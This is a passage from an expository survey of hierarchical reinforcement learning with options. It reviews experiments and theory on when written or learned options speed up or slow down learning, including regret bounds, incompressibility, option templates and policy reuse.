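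### Taxi and Minecraft

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues tested learnable options in two small worlds. In the first, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to deliver two passengers, and the only reward is 1 when both have arrived. The program contains four options, one for picking up and one for dropping off each passenger. The researchers compared three agents, with five random seeds for each:

- one had complete options and learned only the policy over options;
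- one had only the start and stop conditions, and learned the sub-policies as well;
- one used ordinary Q-learning with no options.

Both agents with options learned faster than the agent without them. The results appear as learning curves rather than episode counts, so the gain is hard to quantify.

The initiation sets contain much of the knowledge. The taxi can start fetching a passenger only when it is empty, and can start a delivery only for the passenger on board. If the outer learner chooses only among the four options, its only choice in each episode is whom to fetch first, and either order completes the task. The agent with complete options therefore has almost nothing to learn. The agent with only start and stop conditions is a better test, since it still has to learn how to drive to each passenger and each destination.

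The agents also explored at different rates. The inner learners and the ordinary Q-learner acted at random on 10% of steps, while the outer learners chose at random only 1% of the time. Some of the complete options' advantage could come from fewer random moves.

The second world is a ten-by-ten version of Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and crafts objects at workshops. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it holds the required object. Three of the program's seven options are complete. They build a plank, a stick and a ladder, each by repeating the action "use". The other four, which collect wood and travel to three workshops, are learnable.

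Both levels used DDQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks that limits overestimation of values. The agent with the program learned to solve the task, while a DDQN agent without it did not come close to solving it. The agent succeeded even though the program was imperfect. As printed, the ladder option's initiation set checks for a stick and a plank but not for a workshop, so the outer learner had to learn where starting the option was worthwhile.

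This comparison shows that the two-level agent works, but it is a poor measure of how much the program helped. The settings differed in several ways:

| Setting | Agent without the program | Outer learner | Inner learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until exploration reaches its minimum | 10,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Final exploration rate | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
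| Time limit in steps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Width of the layer that combines the inputs | 256 | 64 | 64 |

The exploration schedule is the biggest concern. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so the agent without the program may have had only ten full-length episodes before it stopped exploring entirely. If it hadn't found the reward by then, it was unlikely to find it later. A longer schedule might not have helped, but the experiment can't rule out that it would have.

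### Using an option before learning it

The agents described so far learn a skill by practising it, and can't judge how useful it is until they have learned it. In Dutta and colleagues' approach, the agent judges a skill's usefulness first. Their paper's title refers to an experiment in which infants who couldn't yet grasp objects wore Velcro mittens that let them pick up toys. These infants later learned to grasp faster than others.

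The equivalent for an agent is an option template, which has an initiation set, a termination condition and a distribution over the states in which the option might end. When the agent calls a template that it hasn't learned yet, the simulator moves it directly to one of those end states. Training then goes from the top down:

1. The agent learns the whole task with the templates as actions.
2. It takes each template it used and trains a policy to reach that template's termination condition within a time limit. To find realistic starting points, it runs the policies it has already learned until they call the template.
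3. While it trains one template, it continues to jump through any others that still have no policy.
4. It moves on when the policy's success rate exceeds a threshold, or after a maximum number of episodes.

In a crafting game on a twelve-by-twelve grid, the agent needs an axe to reach a gem. It first learns to get the gem, using a template that gives it an axe. It then learns to make an axe, using templates that supply a stick and iron, then to make a stick, using a template that supplies wood, and finally to collect wood. Learning the whole chain took 12,826 episodes on average over ten random seeds. The sketch-based training of Andreas and colleagues took more than 3 million to solve the same task. A similar chain for getting gold took 10,516 episodes, compared with more than 2.65 million for sketch-based training.

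The first of these gains is a factor of over 230, but it reflects a large difference in knowledge. A sketch contains only names, and the agent that uses it trains on a family of tasks at once. The template agent has precise stop conditions and a simulator that can bring about any of them on request. Dutta and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, with an agent that learned the same sub-tasks from the bottom up. The template agent earned more reward at every level of the hierarchy. The researchers suggest that imperfect lower skills interfered with learning at the upper levels of the bottom-up agent, whereas a template never fails.

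On the ten-choice lock, a template for the first half would save almost no episodes. The agent would need about 32 episodes to find the second half and another 32 to find the first. Templates should help more when a program lists many skills but only some are worth having, or when the best way to perform a skill depends on where the agent will use it.

The other two experiments rely more on handwritten code. In one, a robot arm stacks blocks. The simulator couldn't jump between states, so handwritten controllers carried out the templates, and the agent also received demonstrations. It learned to stack three blocks in 450,000 steps and four in 600,000. An earlier method that learned from demonstrations needed at least 350 million steps for three blocks and 800 million for four. But even at its lowest level, the template agent chose among handwritten controllers for reaching, picking up and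 releasing blocks, so it never learned to control the arm directly. A second comparison is better evidence for the hierarchy. Dutta and colleagues gave another agent the same controllers without the upper level, and it earned only a third of the reward after twice as many steps.

In simulated football, the template agent controlled all eleven players. Against the hardest opponent, it won by an average of 2.0 goals after 2.1 million steps. An agent that chose directly among the low-level routines won by an average of 0.26 goals after 4.2 million steps. A published agent that used deep Q-learning won by 0.27 after 500 million steps, though it controlled only one player and didn't have the routines. Against the easiest opponent, the published agent won by 8.2 goals and the template agent by 5.8.

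Outside a simulator, a sub-task cannot simply be completed for the agent. Dutta and colleagues propose temporary aids, such as Velcro on a robot's gripper, or a slow handwritten policy that eventually completes the sub-task. With the second option, a person must still write the behaviour, although the agent may later improve on it.

### Knowing only the order of the sub-tasks

The policy sketches of Andreas and colleagues have no stop conditions from which to build a pseudo-reward, so the agent learns only from the reward at the end of the full task. Andreas and colleagues report that an agent starting with random behaviour practically never finds that reward on tasks with four or five sub-tasks.

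The agent gets around this by sharing sub-policies with shorter tasks. After collecting a batch of 2,000 samples, the agent updates the sub-policy for each name $b$ with a policy gradient:

$$\theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b + \frac{\alpha}{D} \sum_i \nabla \log \pi_b(a_i|s_i)\,\big(q_i - c_\tau(s_i)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $D$ is the batch size, $q_i$ is the return that followed action $a_i$, and $c_\tau(s_i)$ is the return that the agent currently expects in task $\tau$. Each task has its own "critic" to estimate $c_\tau$, because tasks share sub-policies but not rewards. A return of 0.5 is low for a task where the agent usually gets 0.9, but high for one where it usually gets 0.1. With a single critic for both, the sub-policy for getting wood would receive credit or blame for the difficulty of the task.

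Training begins with the shortest sketches. When the average reward reaches 0.8 on every task in use, the agent adds tasks that are one sub-task longer. Within the current set, it practises a task more often the further its average reward is from the maximum. Both parts of this schedule sped up learning. Replacing the critic with a single constant for all tasks and states cut performance after 3 million episodes by more than half.

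Andreas and colleagues measured the following completion rates in their crafting game. For the last two columns, they withheld two tasks with four sub-tasks each during training.

| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks, with a sketch and no further learning | New tasks, learning without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sub-policy per name | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| One network that reads the whole sketch | 49% | 1% | not applicable |
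| A separate network for each task | 44% | not applicable | 1% |
| Option–critic, which discovers its own options | 47% | not applicable | 42% |

The second row is the most informative because that agent had the same sketches. Its failure on new tasks suggests that the names help mainly by dividing the policy into reusable pieces. When no sketch was available, the agent with one sub-policy per name treated the names as actions and learned which order worked. Option–critic also reached 42% on new tasks without any human knowledge, so the advantage of sketches on those tasks is smaller than the other two rows suggest.

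### Start conditions as memory

An initiation set normally depends on the current state, which assumes that the agent can observe that state. Steckelmacher, Roijers and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Memoryless Options and Option-Observation Initiation Sets*, study partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which it can't. Their robot carries objects to a base from two terminals, one green and one blue. It can tell whether a terminal is empty only when it is there, but has to decide at the base which terminal to visit next. The base always looks the same, so a policy based only on the current observation can't make the right decision.

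Their solution is to let an option's initiation set depend on which option has just finished as well as on the current observation $x_t$. If $\Omega$ is the set of observations and $O$ the set of options, then

$$I_o \subseteq \Omega \times (O \cup \{\emptyset\})$$

where $\emptyset$ stands for the start of the episode. The author can now write two copies of "return to base" with identical behaviour. The robot uses one after finding a terminal full and the other after finding it empty. At the base, different options are available after each copy, so the choice of copy serves as a memory.

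Steckelmacher and colleagues prove that such options can reproduce any finite state controller, a standard kind of policy with a fixed number of memory states. Ordinary options can't reproduce all of these controllers. For example, they can't alternate between two actions forever when every observation is identical. The proof uses one single-step option for each ordered pair of memory states and one more for each possible first state, or 110 options for a controller with 10 memory states. Longer-lasting options need far fewer copies. The robot had twelve options, four copies each of "go to red", "go to green" and "go to blue", and the agent had to learn what to use each copy for.

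In 20 simulated runs, the robot learned to perform as well as an expert-written policy. It failed with ordinary initiation sets. A recurrent neural network, which learns what to store in memory, also succeeded but took more than twice as many episodes.

A second experiment gave the agent even less knowledge. The agent had to copy a string of letters while dropping one letter from each pair of Bs or Ds. It started with two options that had no policies or termination conditions, and the only rule was that the second option could not follow itself. The agent learned to copy letters with the first option and skip them with the second. With 16 options and random rules in place of the designed one, the agent still did well on average, but some runs took much longer.

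Steckelmacher and colleagues also tested incomplete sets of options in a maze with eight possible goals. An agent with all 14 options learned the optimal policy. Another agent, with only four options, could not reach half of the goals but still outperformed one with all 14 options and ordinary initiation sets.

### When the behaviour is known but not its limits

Sometimes a person can write a policy but doesn't know when the agent should use it. *Optimal Policy Switching Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Comanici and Precup, 2010) takes the policies as given and learns their termination conditions. The agent adjusts the probability of stopping in each state by following the gradient of the expected return. This can be a much smaller problem than learning behaviour. Suppose one written policy is right for the first part of the lock and another for the rest. There are only nine places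 to switch, so an agent that tries each once will open the lock within nine episodes.

Graves, Jin and Luo (2020), in *LISPR*, learn the initiation set instead. The agent estimates $G(s)$, the return it can expect if it follows the written policy from state $s$ onwards. It then uses the written policy only in the states

$$L = \{\, s : G(s) \ge \tau(s) \,\}$$

and a learned policy everywhere else. The threshold $\tau(s)$ is the value of the learned policy, so the agent follows whichever policy promises more. If both estimates are exact, the combination is at least as good as either policy in every state. In practice, learned values tend to be too high, which makes the agent neglect the written policy. Graves and colleagues therefore use the value of the combined policy as the threshold.

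The test is strict because $G$ depends on the written policy's entire remaining run. If a program for the lock is wrong only at the fourth choice, $G$ is zero at each of the first four positions. Once the learned policy has any chance of success from these positions, the agent stops using the program there, even at the first three, where the program is right.

In the main experiment with a handwritten policy, a robot had to reach a destination among moving pedestrians. It earned 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. The written policy steered straight towards the destination and ignored people, and its average return was just under 0.1. Graves and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. With the written policy, the agent learned the task in about 100,000 updates, while the same algorithm learning from scratch took up to 1 million. (They also give 500,000 as the total number of updates,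 so the second figure may refer to steps in the environment.) However, a different algorithm that learned from scratch, with carefully tuned exploration, did nearly as well as the assisted agent. The written policy seems to have helped mostly by leading the agent to the destination often enough to learn from the reward.

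## How correct options can slow learning, and what limits their benefit

An option can slow an agent's learning even when it does exactly what its author intended. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) showed this in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, using a small maze that looks ideal for options.

### Perfect routes to every doorway

Walls divide the maze into four rooms, and four doorways connect them. The agent starts at a random place in the upper left room, and its only reward is 1 for reaching a goal near the lower right corner. It can move up, down, left or right, but a fifth of its moves slip sideways. In most of the experiments, all values start at 0 and the agent makes 10% of its decisions at random.

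Jong and colleagues supplied four options, one for each doorway, that follow the best route to that doorway from anywhere in the maze. Most of the agents also kept their ordinary moves, so the options added to their choices without removing any. The researchers varied when and where the options were available, and averaged the results of 50 runs for each agent.

| Agent | Learning compared with Q-learning without options |
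|---|---|
| Options everywhere from the first episode | Much slower |
| Options everywhere, but only after 20 episodes | The same for 20 episodes, then rapid improvement |
| Options from the first episode, except in the goal's room | Faster |
| Options from the first episode, with optimistic initial values | The same, if Q-learning also starts with optimistic values |
| No options, but experience replay after 20 episodes | Faster, by as much as an agent that used the replay to learn options |
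| Only options outside the goal's room, only ordinary moves inside it | Much faster |
| Only options outside the goal's room, both inside it | Poor early exploration, as with options everywhere |

The options slow learning before the agent receives its first reward. Until then every value is 0, so the agent picks at random from the available moves and options, and any option it picks takes it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. With only the four moves to choose from, a random agent follows a given five-step path with probability $1/4^5$, or 1 in 1,024. Adding four options lowers the probability to $1/8^5$, or 1 in 32,768.

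This count ignores slips and the many other routes to the goal, but it shows how the harm grows with the length of the route. The two figures differ by a factor of 32 because the agent must avoid the options five times in a row. For a ten-step route, the factor would be 1,024. In general, adding $O$ options to $A$ actions makes a given path of $L$ single actions less likely by a factor of $((A+O)/A)^L$. The options also bring the agent to the goal's room more often, but in this maze that did not make up for this harm.

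Waiting 20 episodes before introducing the options avoids the problem because by then the agent has learned roughly where the goal is and can recognize when going to a doorway would take it further away. However, the options provide no help at the start, when an agent on a sparse-reward task needs it most. Barring the options from the goal's room keeps the early help, but the expert has to know which room contains the goal, even though writing four correct options doesn't require this.

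Learnable options also did badly here. An agent that had to learn the routes to the doorways during the task was much slower than plain Q-learning. Jong and colleagues attribute this more to the same exploration problem than to the routes being only partly learned.

### Gains that come from somewhere else

Experience replay means storing past steps and using them for further updates. Many programs that discover their own options use it to learn the route to each new sub-goal. Jong and colleagues gave one agent its sub-goals and let it learn the routes this way after 20 episodes. Another agent had no options and replayed its whole stored experience four times, which took the same number of updates. The two agents improved equally. The faster learning attributed to options in earlier experiments may therefore have come only from replay.

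Optimistic initial values removed both the harm and the benefit. An optimistic agent starts with every value at or above the highest return it could earn. Each attempt then tends to lower the value of whatever the agent just did, which makes the alternatives look better. The agent can't keep returning to the same doorway, because the option's value soon drops below that of the moves leading away from it.

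The agent can't settle on a good option until it has tried every other choice in a state often enough to rule it out. Jong and colleagues gave one optimistic agent a fifth option that followed the best route to the goal from everywhere. Choosing that option every time would have been optimal from the first episode, but the agent learned no faster than plain Q-learning.

### Adding options or replacing actions

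The options made a large difference when they replaced the ordinary moves outside the goal's room. An agent that uses only options there always ends up in one of four doorways. Once it reaches the goal's room, it has only about two dozen cells to explore, instead of the 104 in the whole maze. Optimism would not undo this gain, because the agent can't try moves that have been removed.

The lock example illustrates the same difference numerically. Suppose a person knows the first five choices and writes them as one option, which works only if the agent starts it at the beginning. The agent picks at random from whatever is available.

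| What the agent can choose | Chance of opening the lock |
|---|---|
| Single choices only | 1 in 1,024 |
| Single choices, plus the option at every position | 1 in 720 |
| Single choices, plus the option at the first position only | 1 in 90 |
| The option at the first position, single choices after it | 1 in 32 |

In the second case, the agent can open the lock with the option and five correct single choices, or with ten correct single choices. Each choice has probability 1/3, so the total probability of success is $1/3^6 + 1/3^{10}$, barely better than with no option. The person has solved half the task, but almost all of the benefit disappears because a useless third choice is available at nine positions. An accurate initiation set recovers most of the benefit, and removing the single choices at the start recovers the rest.

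Replacing ordinary actions with options is a hard constraint, so the agent can't correct a mistake in an option. In the maze, an agent with only the doorway options could never reach the goal, because the goal is not in a doorway. The expert therefore has to know where the agent can do without its ordinary actions, which is often harder than writing the options.

### How much the solutions have in common

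The usefulness of options also depends on the task. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) studies tasks with deterministic actions and a single reward at the goal, and measures two kinds of difficulty. Both definitions use a distribution $p$ over starting states that reflects how much each one matters.

The *learning difficulty* is

$$J_{\text{learn}} = |A|\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}[\ell(s)]$$

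where $|A|$ is the number of available actions, including any options, and $\ell(s)$ is the length of the shortest solution from $s$. The reasoning is that value moves back one decision at a time, and for each of these steps the agent needs experience of every action. An option shortens the solutions but lengthens the list of actions.

The *exploration difficulty* is

$$J_{\text{explore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p}[-\log_2 q(s)]$$

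where $q(s)$ is the probability that random choices solve the task from $s$. (Li and colleagues also let the random agent give up with a small probability at each step.) For the five-step path in the maze, this difficulty is 10 with four moves and 15 after the addition of four options. On the lock, the five-choice option available everywhere reduces the learning difficulty from $2 \times 10 = 20$ to $3 \times 6 = 18$, and the exploration difficulty from 10 to 9.5.

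How far options can reduce the learning difficulty depends on how much the solutions from different states have in common. Li and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call incompressibility. For *macroactions*, which are options that play a fixed sequence of actions, it is

$$\text{IC} = \sup_{0<\varepsilon<1} \frac{\text{Ent}(p) - \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}[\ell(s)]\,\log\frac{|A_0|}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

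where $\text{Ent}(p)$ is the entropy of the starting states, $A_0$ is the set of ordinary actions, and no two states share a solution. The fraction compares the information needed to pick out one solution with the information needed to write it down action by action. With four actions, a ten-step solution takes 20 bits to write down. If there are 65,536 equally likely starting states, picking one out takes 16 bits, and the ratio is 0.8. If there are only eight, it takes 3 bits, and the ratio is 0.15. (The terms in $\varepsilon$ allow for solutions of different lengths, and lower both figures somewhat when solutions are this short.)

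Li and colleagues prove that if $A_+$ is the set of actions after adding options, then

$$\frac{J_{\text{learn}}(A_+)}{J_{\text{learn}}(A_0)} \;\ge\; \frac{|A_+|\log|A_0|}{|A_0|\log|A_+|}\;\text{IC}$$

The first factor is a penalty for the longer list of actions. Adding two macroactions to four ordinary actions makes this factor $(6 \log 4)/(4 \log 6)$, or about 1.16. At an incompressibility of 0.8, the ratio is then at least 0.93, so no pair of macroactions can reduce the learning difficulty by more than 7%. At 0.15, the ratio is at least 0.17, which allows a reduction of up to 83% but doesn't guarantee any. With four ordinary actions and an incompressibility above about 0.93, every set of macroactions makes learning harder.

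More flexible options can do better than macroactions. "Walk until you reach a wall" works from many distances, while a macroaction needs a separate sequence for each. For such options, the theorem replaces $\text{Ent}(p)$ with the entropy of the solutions as written with the options, which falls when several states share the same solution. This is a reason to give options stop conditions instead of writing them as fixed sequences.

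The corresponding bound for exploration has no penalty for a longer list. Li and colleagues also prove that in some tasks a set of options can make exploration easier but learning harder. They conclude that options are better at helping an agent find rewards than at helping it learn from rewards it has found. In some tasks, though, every possible set of macroactions makes exploration harder. The solutions to these tasks look like random sequences, so a macroaction that favours some sequences must neglect others that matter just as much.

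### Four tasks, from a cliff to a cube

Li and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks. In Cliff Walking, an agent crosses a small grid without stepping off a cliff. In CompILE2, the agent picks up two objects in the right order. The other two tasks are the sliding 8-puzzle and a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube. The options came from LOVE, a program that discovers options by compressing sequences of behaviour.

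| Task | Incompressibility | Training steps with options, as a fraction of steps without |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 0.00 | 0.000007 |
| CompILE2 | 0.15 | 0.00023 |
| 8-puzzle | 0.52 | 0.64 ± 0.19 |
| Rubik's cube | 0.81 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |

The gap between the two grid worlds and the two puzzles is very large and in the direction the theory predicts. The difference between the two puzzles is well within the uncertainty. The table can't show any harm from the options, because the researchers recorded a ratio of 1 whenever the options failed to help.

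Cliff Walking is an extreme case. It has only one starting state, so a single macroaction can contain the entire solution. The same is true of the lock. Incompressibility therefore measures how much a good option could help, but not how hard it is for a person or program to find one.

A separate test used 31 sets of macroactions for each task, most of them random. The best set again helped more on tasks with lower incompressibility. A poor set could greatly slow learning. On Cliff Walking, the number of training steps varied by seven orders of magnitude between sets, mostly because some macroactions made a random agent drift away from the goal.

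The two measures of difficulty also predicted training time fairly well across these sets. Most of the correlations were around 0.7 or higher, although the lowest was 0.40. These correlations are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the relative weight of the two measures to maximise each one and left out runs in which the agent never learned the task.

The main theorems apply only to deterministic tasks with sparse rewards, a finite list of actions and deterministic options, so they don't cover Jong and colleagues' maze, where moves can slip. They also assume that options are added to the ordinary moves and that every action is available everywhere. This excludes smaller initiation sets and the removal of ordinary moves, the two changes that helped most in the maze.

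### Regret with a fixed set of options

Another line of theory covers random outcomes and allows options to replace actions. It measures regret, the reward that an agent loses while learning, compared with following the best policy from the start. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, consider an agent that learns without episodes and makes $n$ decisions over $T$ steps. They show that

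$$\text{regret} = \text{regret within the options} + T(\rho^* - \rho^*_O)$$

where $\rho^*$ is the best possible average reward per step and $\rho^*_O$ is the best that the options allow. The last term is the permanent cost of a restrictive program. It grows with every step the agent takes, so over a long enough run it outweighs any gain in learning speed. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) takes this equation as the motivation for a new algorithm, on the grounds that a small set of options may not be expressive enough.

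For the regret within the options, Fruit and Lazaric analyse an optimistic algorithm. It estimates the outcome of every option, keeps track of how uncertain each estimate is, and plans as if the most favourable plausible outcome were true. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards of at most 1 per step, the bounds are

$$\text{ordinary actions: } D S\sqrt{A T} \qquad\quad \text{options: } \big(D_O S_O + \tau_{\max}\sqrt{S_O}\big)\sqrt{O n}$$

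Here $S$ is the number of states, $S_O$ the number of states in which an option can start or stop, and $\tau_{\max}$ the longest duration of an option. The diameter $D$ is the time needed to travel between the two states furthest apart, and $D_O$ is the same quantity for an agent that can use only the options.

If the options leave the diameter and the number of states about the same and are not too long, the ratio of the two bounds is roughly $\sqrt{On/(AT)}$. Four options that replace four actions and last nine steps on average would cut the bound to a third. Fruit and Lazaric acknowledge that comparing upper bounds can mislead, but argue that it is reasonable here because they derived both bounds in much the same way.

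Their example is an open grid in which four options replace the four moves. Each option moves in one direction for a random number of steps, up to $m$. On a grid $w$ cells wide, the ratio of the bounds is at most about

$$\Big(1 + \frac{2m^2}{w}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2}{m+1}}$$

if the grid is large compared with $m$. For $w = 100$ this gives 0.83 with $m = 4$ but 1.28 with $m = 10$, so longer options are not always better. In simulations, the measured regret followed the same pattern. It fell as $m$ increased, reached a minimum and then rose above the regret of an agent with ordinary moves.

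Making each of these options move exactly $m$ steps is a small change, but it removes their benefit. The agent can still follow a best policy, but it may be unable to reach the next cell until a random restart puts it somewhere else. The diameter grows by a factor of $1 + m^2$, and no choice of $m$ meets Fruit and Lazaric's condition for an improvement. An expert who checks only that the options allow the best solution would miss this problem, because the agent must also be able to move between cells while it is still looking for that solution.

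The favourable comparison holds only for options with a limited duration. If an option can revisit a state before it stops, as the doorway options can when moves slip, its duration has no upper limit, and the bound for options eventually becomes worse than the one for ordinary actions. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this is a real weakness of options or a result of how they proved the bound.

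### Decisions per episode

For tasks with episodes of fixed length, the number of decisions per episode takes over the role of $n$. Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms*, derive a bound for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps:

$$d\sqrt{SOK}\,\big(\bar{T} + \sqrt{S}\,H\big)$$

where $d$ is the average number of decisions in an episode and $\bar{T}$ measures the typical duration of the longest-running option. If options last ten steps on average, $d$ is about $H/10$.

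The same researchers improved on this a year later. Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, reduce the bound to $H\sqrt{SOKd}$ once the number of episodes is large enough. The corresponding bound for ordinary actions is $H\sqrt{SAKH}$, so the ratio is

$$\sqrt{\frac{O\,d}{A\,H}}$$

If ten-step options replace the same number of actions, this ratio is 0.32, while the 2023 bound suggests 0.1. The 0.32 figure is the better guide, because the 2023 comparison used an unnecessarily loose bound for ordinary actions, which exaggerated the saving.

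If an author instead adds four options to the four existing actions, $O = 8$, and the ratio is below 1 only if the average decision lasts more than two steps. If the agent still makes mostly single moves, $d$ stays close to $H$ and the ratio rises to about 1.4. Much of the difference between these positive results and the slow learning in the maze therefore comes from the number of choices. The favourable cases assume no more options than there were actions, while Jong and colleagues' worst agent had twice as many choices as before.

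But a factor of 1.4 is much smaller than the factor of 32 in the five-step count. The bounds describe optimistic agents, which favor whatever they have tried least, while the agent in the maze explored at random. The slowdown from extra options grows exponentially with the distance to the goal for a random explorer, but only with the square root of the number of options for an optimistic one. Extra options did no visible harm to Jong and colleagues' own optimistic agents, which fits this account.

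They may have avoided even the smaller disadvantage because, after every move, they updated their predictions for all the options that would have made the same move. Drappo and colleagues' algorithm, by contrast, uses only the start and end of each option.

*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) compares these two ways of learning and proves the first convergence rates for Q-learning with options when the aim is a high average reward. With both methods, the expected squared error falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ rounds of updates. One of the main terms in the error bound is proportional to the number of options if the agent updates an option only when that option stops, but this factor disappears if the agent updates after every action.

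This supports learning from the steps inside an option, but other constants in the bound can also depend on the options. Each round updates every combination of state and option, so adding options means more updates per round. The analysis also assumes that the learner gets a sample for every combination, so it doesn't address exploration.

### Bounds for options that the agent still has to learn

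All of these bounds assume finished options, but Drappo and colleagues' 2023 paper also covers options that must still be learned. Their agent first spends a fixed number of episodes learning each option and then learns to choose among them. Its regret grows as $K^{2/3}$, faster than the $\sqrt{K}$ of ordinary learning, so any advantage lasts for only a limited number of episodes.

The 2024 algorithm alternates between the two levels in phases that double in length, and keeps one level fixed while the other learns. If no option lasts longer than a fraction $\alpha$ of the episode, the ratio of its regret bound to the lowest regret any method can guarantee with ordinary actions is at most about

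$$C_L\sqrt{\frac{O\,d}{A\,H}} + C_H\sqrt{O\alpha^3}$$

With four actions, four options, ten decisions in an episode of 100 steps and $\alpha = 0.1$, the two square roots are 0.32 and 0.06. Learning the options would then add little to the learning needed to choose among them. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the second root is 0.71, so a few long sub-tasks help much less than many short ones.

The constants $C_L$ and $C_H$ could easily cancel the gain. They measure how rarely the current policies visit the states that the best policies visit, which is a form of coverage. They are guaranteed to be finite only if every policy has some chance of reaching every state at every step. The lock doesn't meet this condition, because an agent whose first choice is wrong never sees the second position. The result also assumes that the best policy for each sub-task is part of a best policy for the whole task, which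 is not true of Dietterich's robot and its two doors. Drappo and colleagues say they don't know whether the constants reflect a limit of the algorithm, the analysis or the problem.

### Whether the hierarchy is necessary

Neither line of theory shows how much of the benefit an agent could get without options. Nachum, Tang and colleagues tested this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using four tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot navigates mazes or pushes blocks. Two-level agents did well, while ordinary agents made almost no progress. In the best two-level agent, the upper level set a new target position every ten steps, and the lower level learned to reach it.

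The researchers first varied the length of these upper-level decisions separately for training and for exploration. Any length above one step was enough for training, but on three of the four tasks, longer decisions tended to help when used for exploration.

They then trained an ordinary agent on a mix of 70% its own experience and 30% a two-level agent's. It performed about as well as the two-level agent on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. To do this, the ordinary agent needed multi-step rewards, where each update added up the real rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate. Multi-step rewards alone had not been enough, so it also needed the experience that the two-level agent had collected.

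Nachum and colleagues gave ordinary agents new ways to explore. One agent switched between a policy for the task and a policy that headed for random targets. Another switched among five policies that were all learning the task. Each matched the two-level agents on three of the four tasks. Switching after several steps usually worked much better than switching after every step, which suggests that the benefit came from keeping to one course of action for a while.

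These agents learned their own sub-policies, so the experiments provide little evidence about options that contain an expert's knowledge of the route. The experiments also used only one kind of robot and one task at a time. Nachum and colleagues note that a hierarchy might still help an agent transfer skills between tasks.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, reach a similar conclusion about option–critic, the method that discovers its own options. In its best-known result, an agent in a four-room maze reaches the goal faster when it has more options. Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after a single step, which removes any benefit from longer routines, and the improvement remained. In one version of the maze, going from one option to eight reduced the expected number of steps to the goal from 963 to 122 with forced stopping, and from 962 to 117 without it.

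The extra options compensated for a fault in exploration. With the original settings, the policy inside each option locks onto the first action that looks good in a state and almost never tries another. Extra options don't correct this, but they reduce the probability that every option has locked onto a bad action in the same state, from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

To fix the exploration directly, Liu and Jing then copied each agent halfway through training and let the copy make 10% of its moves at random. They turned off the random moves for the test and averaged the results over 350 runs and five versions of the maze.

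| Number of options | Steps to the goal, original training | Steps to the goal, with random moves in the second half of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

An agent with one option and better exploration did as well as an agent with eight options and no such improvement, and after the repair the agent with one option did best. A fair test of written options therefore needs a comparison agent that has no options but explores well, because even options that contain no knowledge of the task can look useful when compared with an agent that explores poorly.

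## Letting the written policy choose some of the actions

A rough policy for a whole task can help an agent even if it performs badly by itself. The agent can let the written policy choose some of the actions and learn to choose the others. The simplest way to do this is mixing. At each step, the written policy $\hat\pi$ chooses the action with probability $\beta$, and the learned policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses it otherwise, so the agent follows

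$$\mu(a|s) = \beta\,\hat\pi(a|s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)$$

In a state where the written policy gives no action, the learner always chooses. Usually $\beta$ starts high, when the learner has learned little, and falls during training until the learner chooses every action. Unlike a hard constraint, the written policy then stops limiting the return, although its errors may already have wasted a lot of time.

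### Reusing old policies

In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Fernández and Veloso applied mixing to policies an agent had learned on earlier tasks. Their method needs only the old policy's action in each state, so it can use a written policy instead.

In this version, $\beta$ falls within each episode. It starts at 1, shrinks by 5% after every step and returns to 1 when the next episode begins. The old policy therefore makes about half of the choices around the 14th step and 8% of them at the 50th. When the learner chooses, it acts at random with probability $\beta$ and otherwise takes the action it currently values most. Late in a long episode, almost every action is the one the learner values most, which makes sense because it learns the steps nearest the goal first.

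The experiment used a simulated office of 24 by 21 squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal within 100 steps. The score was the average discounted return over all episodes so far. With a policy for another goal in the same room, the agent scored about 0.2 after 400 episodes. With policies for two very different tasks, it stayed below 0.05, while a purely greedy learner with no help reached almost 0.1. All the old policies were optimal for their own tasks, but whether they helped or harmed learning depended on where the new goal was.

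An author may have several rough policies and not know which one suits the task. Fernández and Veloso let the agent find out by measuring returns. At the start of each episode, it picks policy $j$ with probability

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{\tau W_j}}{\sum_p e^{\tau W_p}}$$

where $W_j$ is the average return of the episodes in which it has picked policy $j$. The candidates include the new policy that the agent is learning. If the agent picks an old policy, it mixes it with the new one as before. If it picks the new one, it follows it greedily. The parameter $\tau$ starts at 0, which makes every policy equally likely, and rises by 0.05 per episode, so the measured returns matter more and more.

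Fernández and Veloso (2013), in *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning*, tracked these quantities for an agent with four old policies, only one of which suited the task. The average returns of the three unsuitable policies settled below 0.05, while the suitable policy's rose to 0.15. The new policy's average return had passed 0.3 by episode 500. At that point $\tau$ is 25, and the formula gives the new policy about 97% of the episodes.

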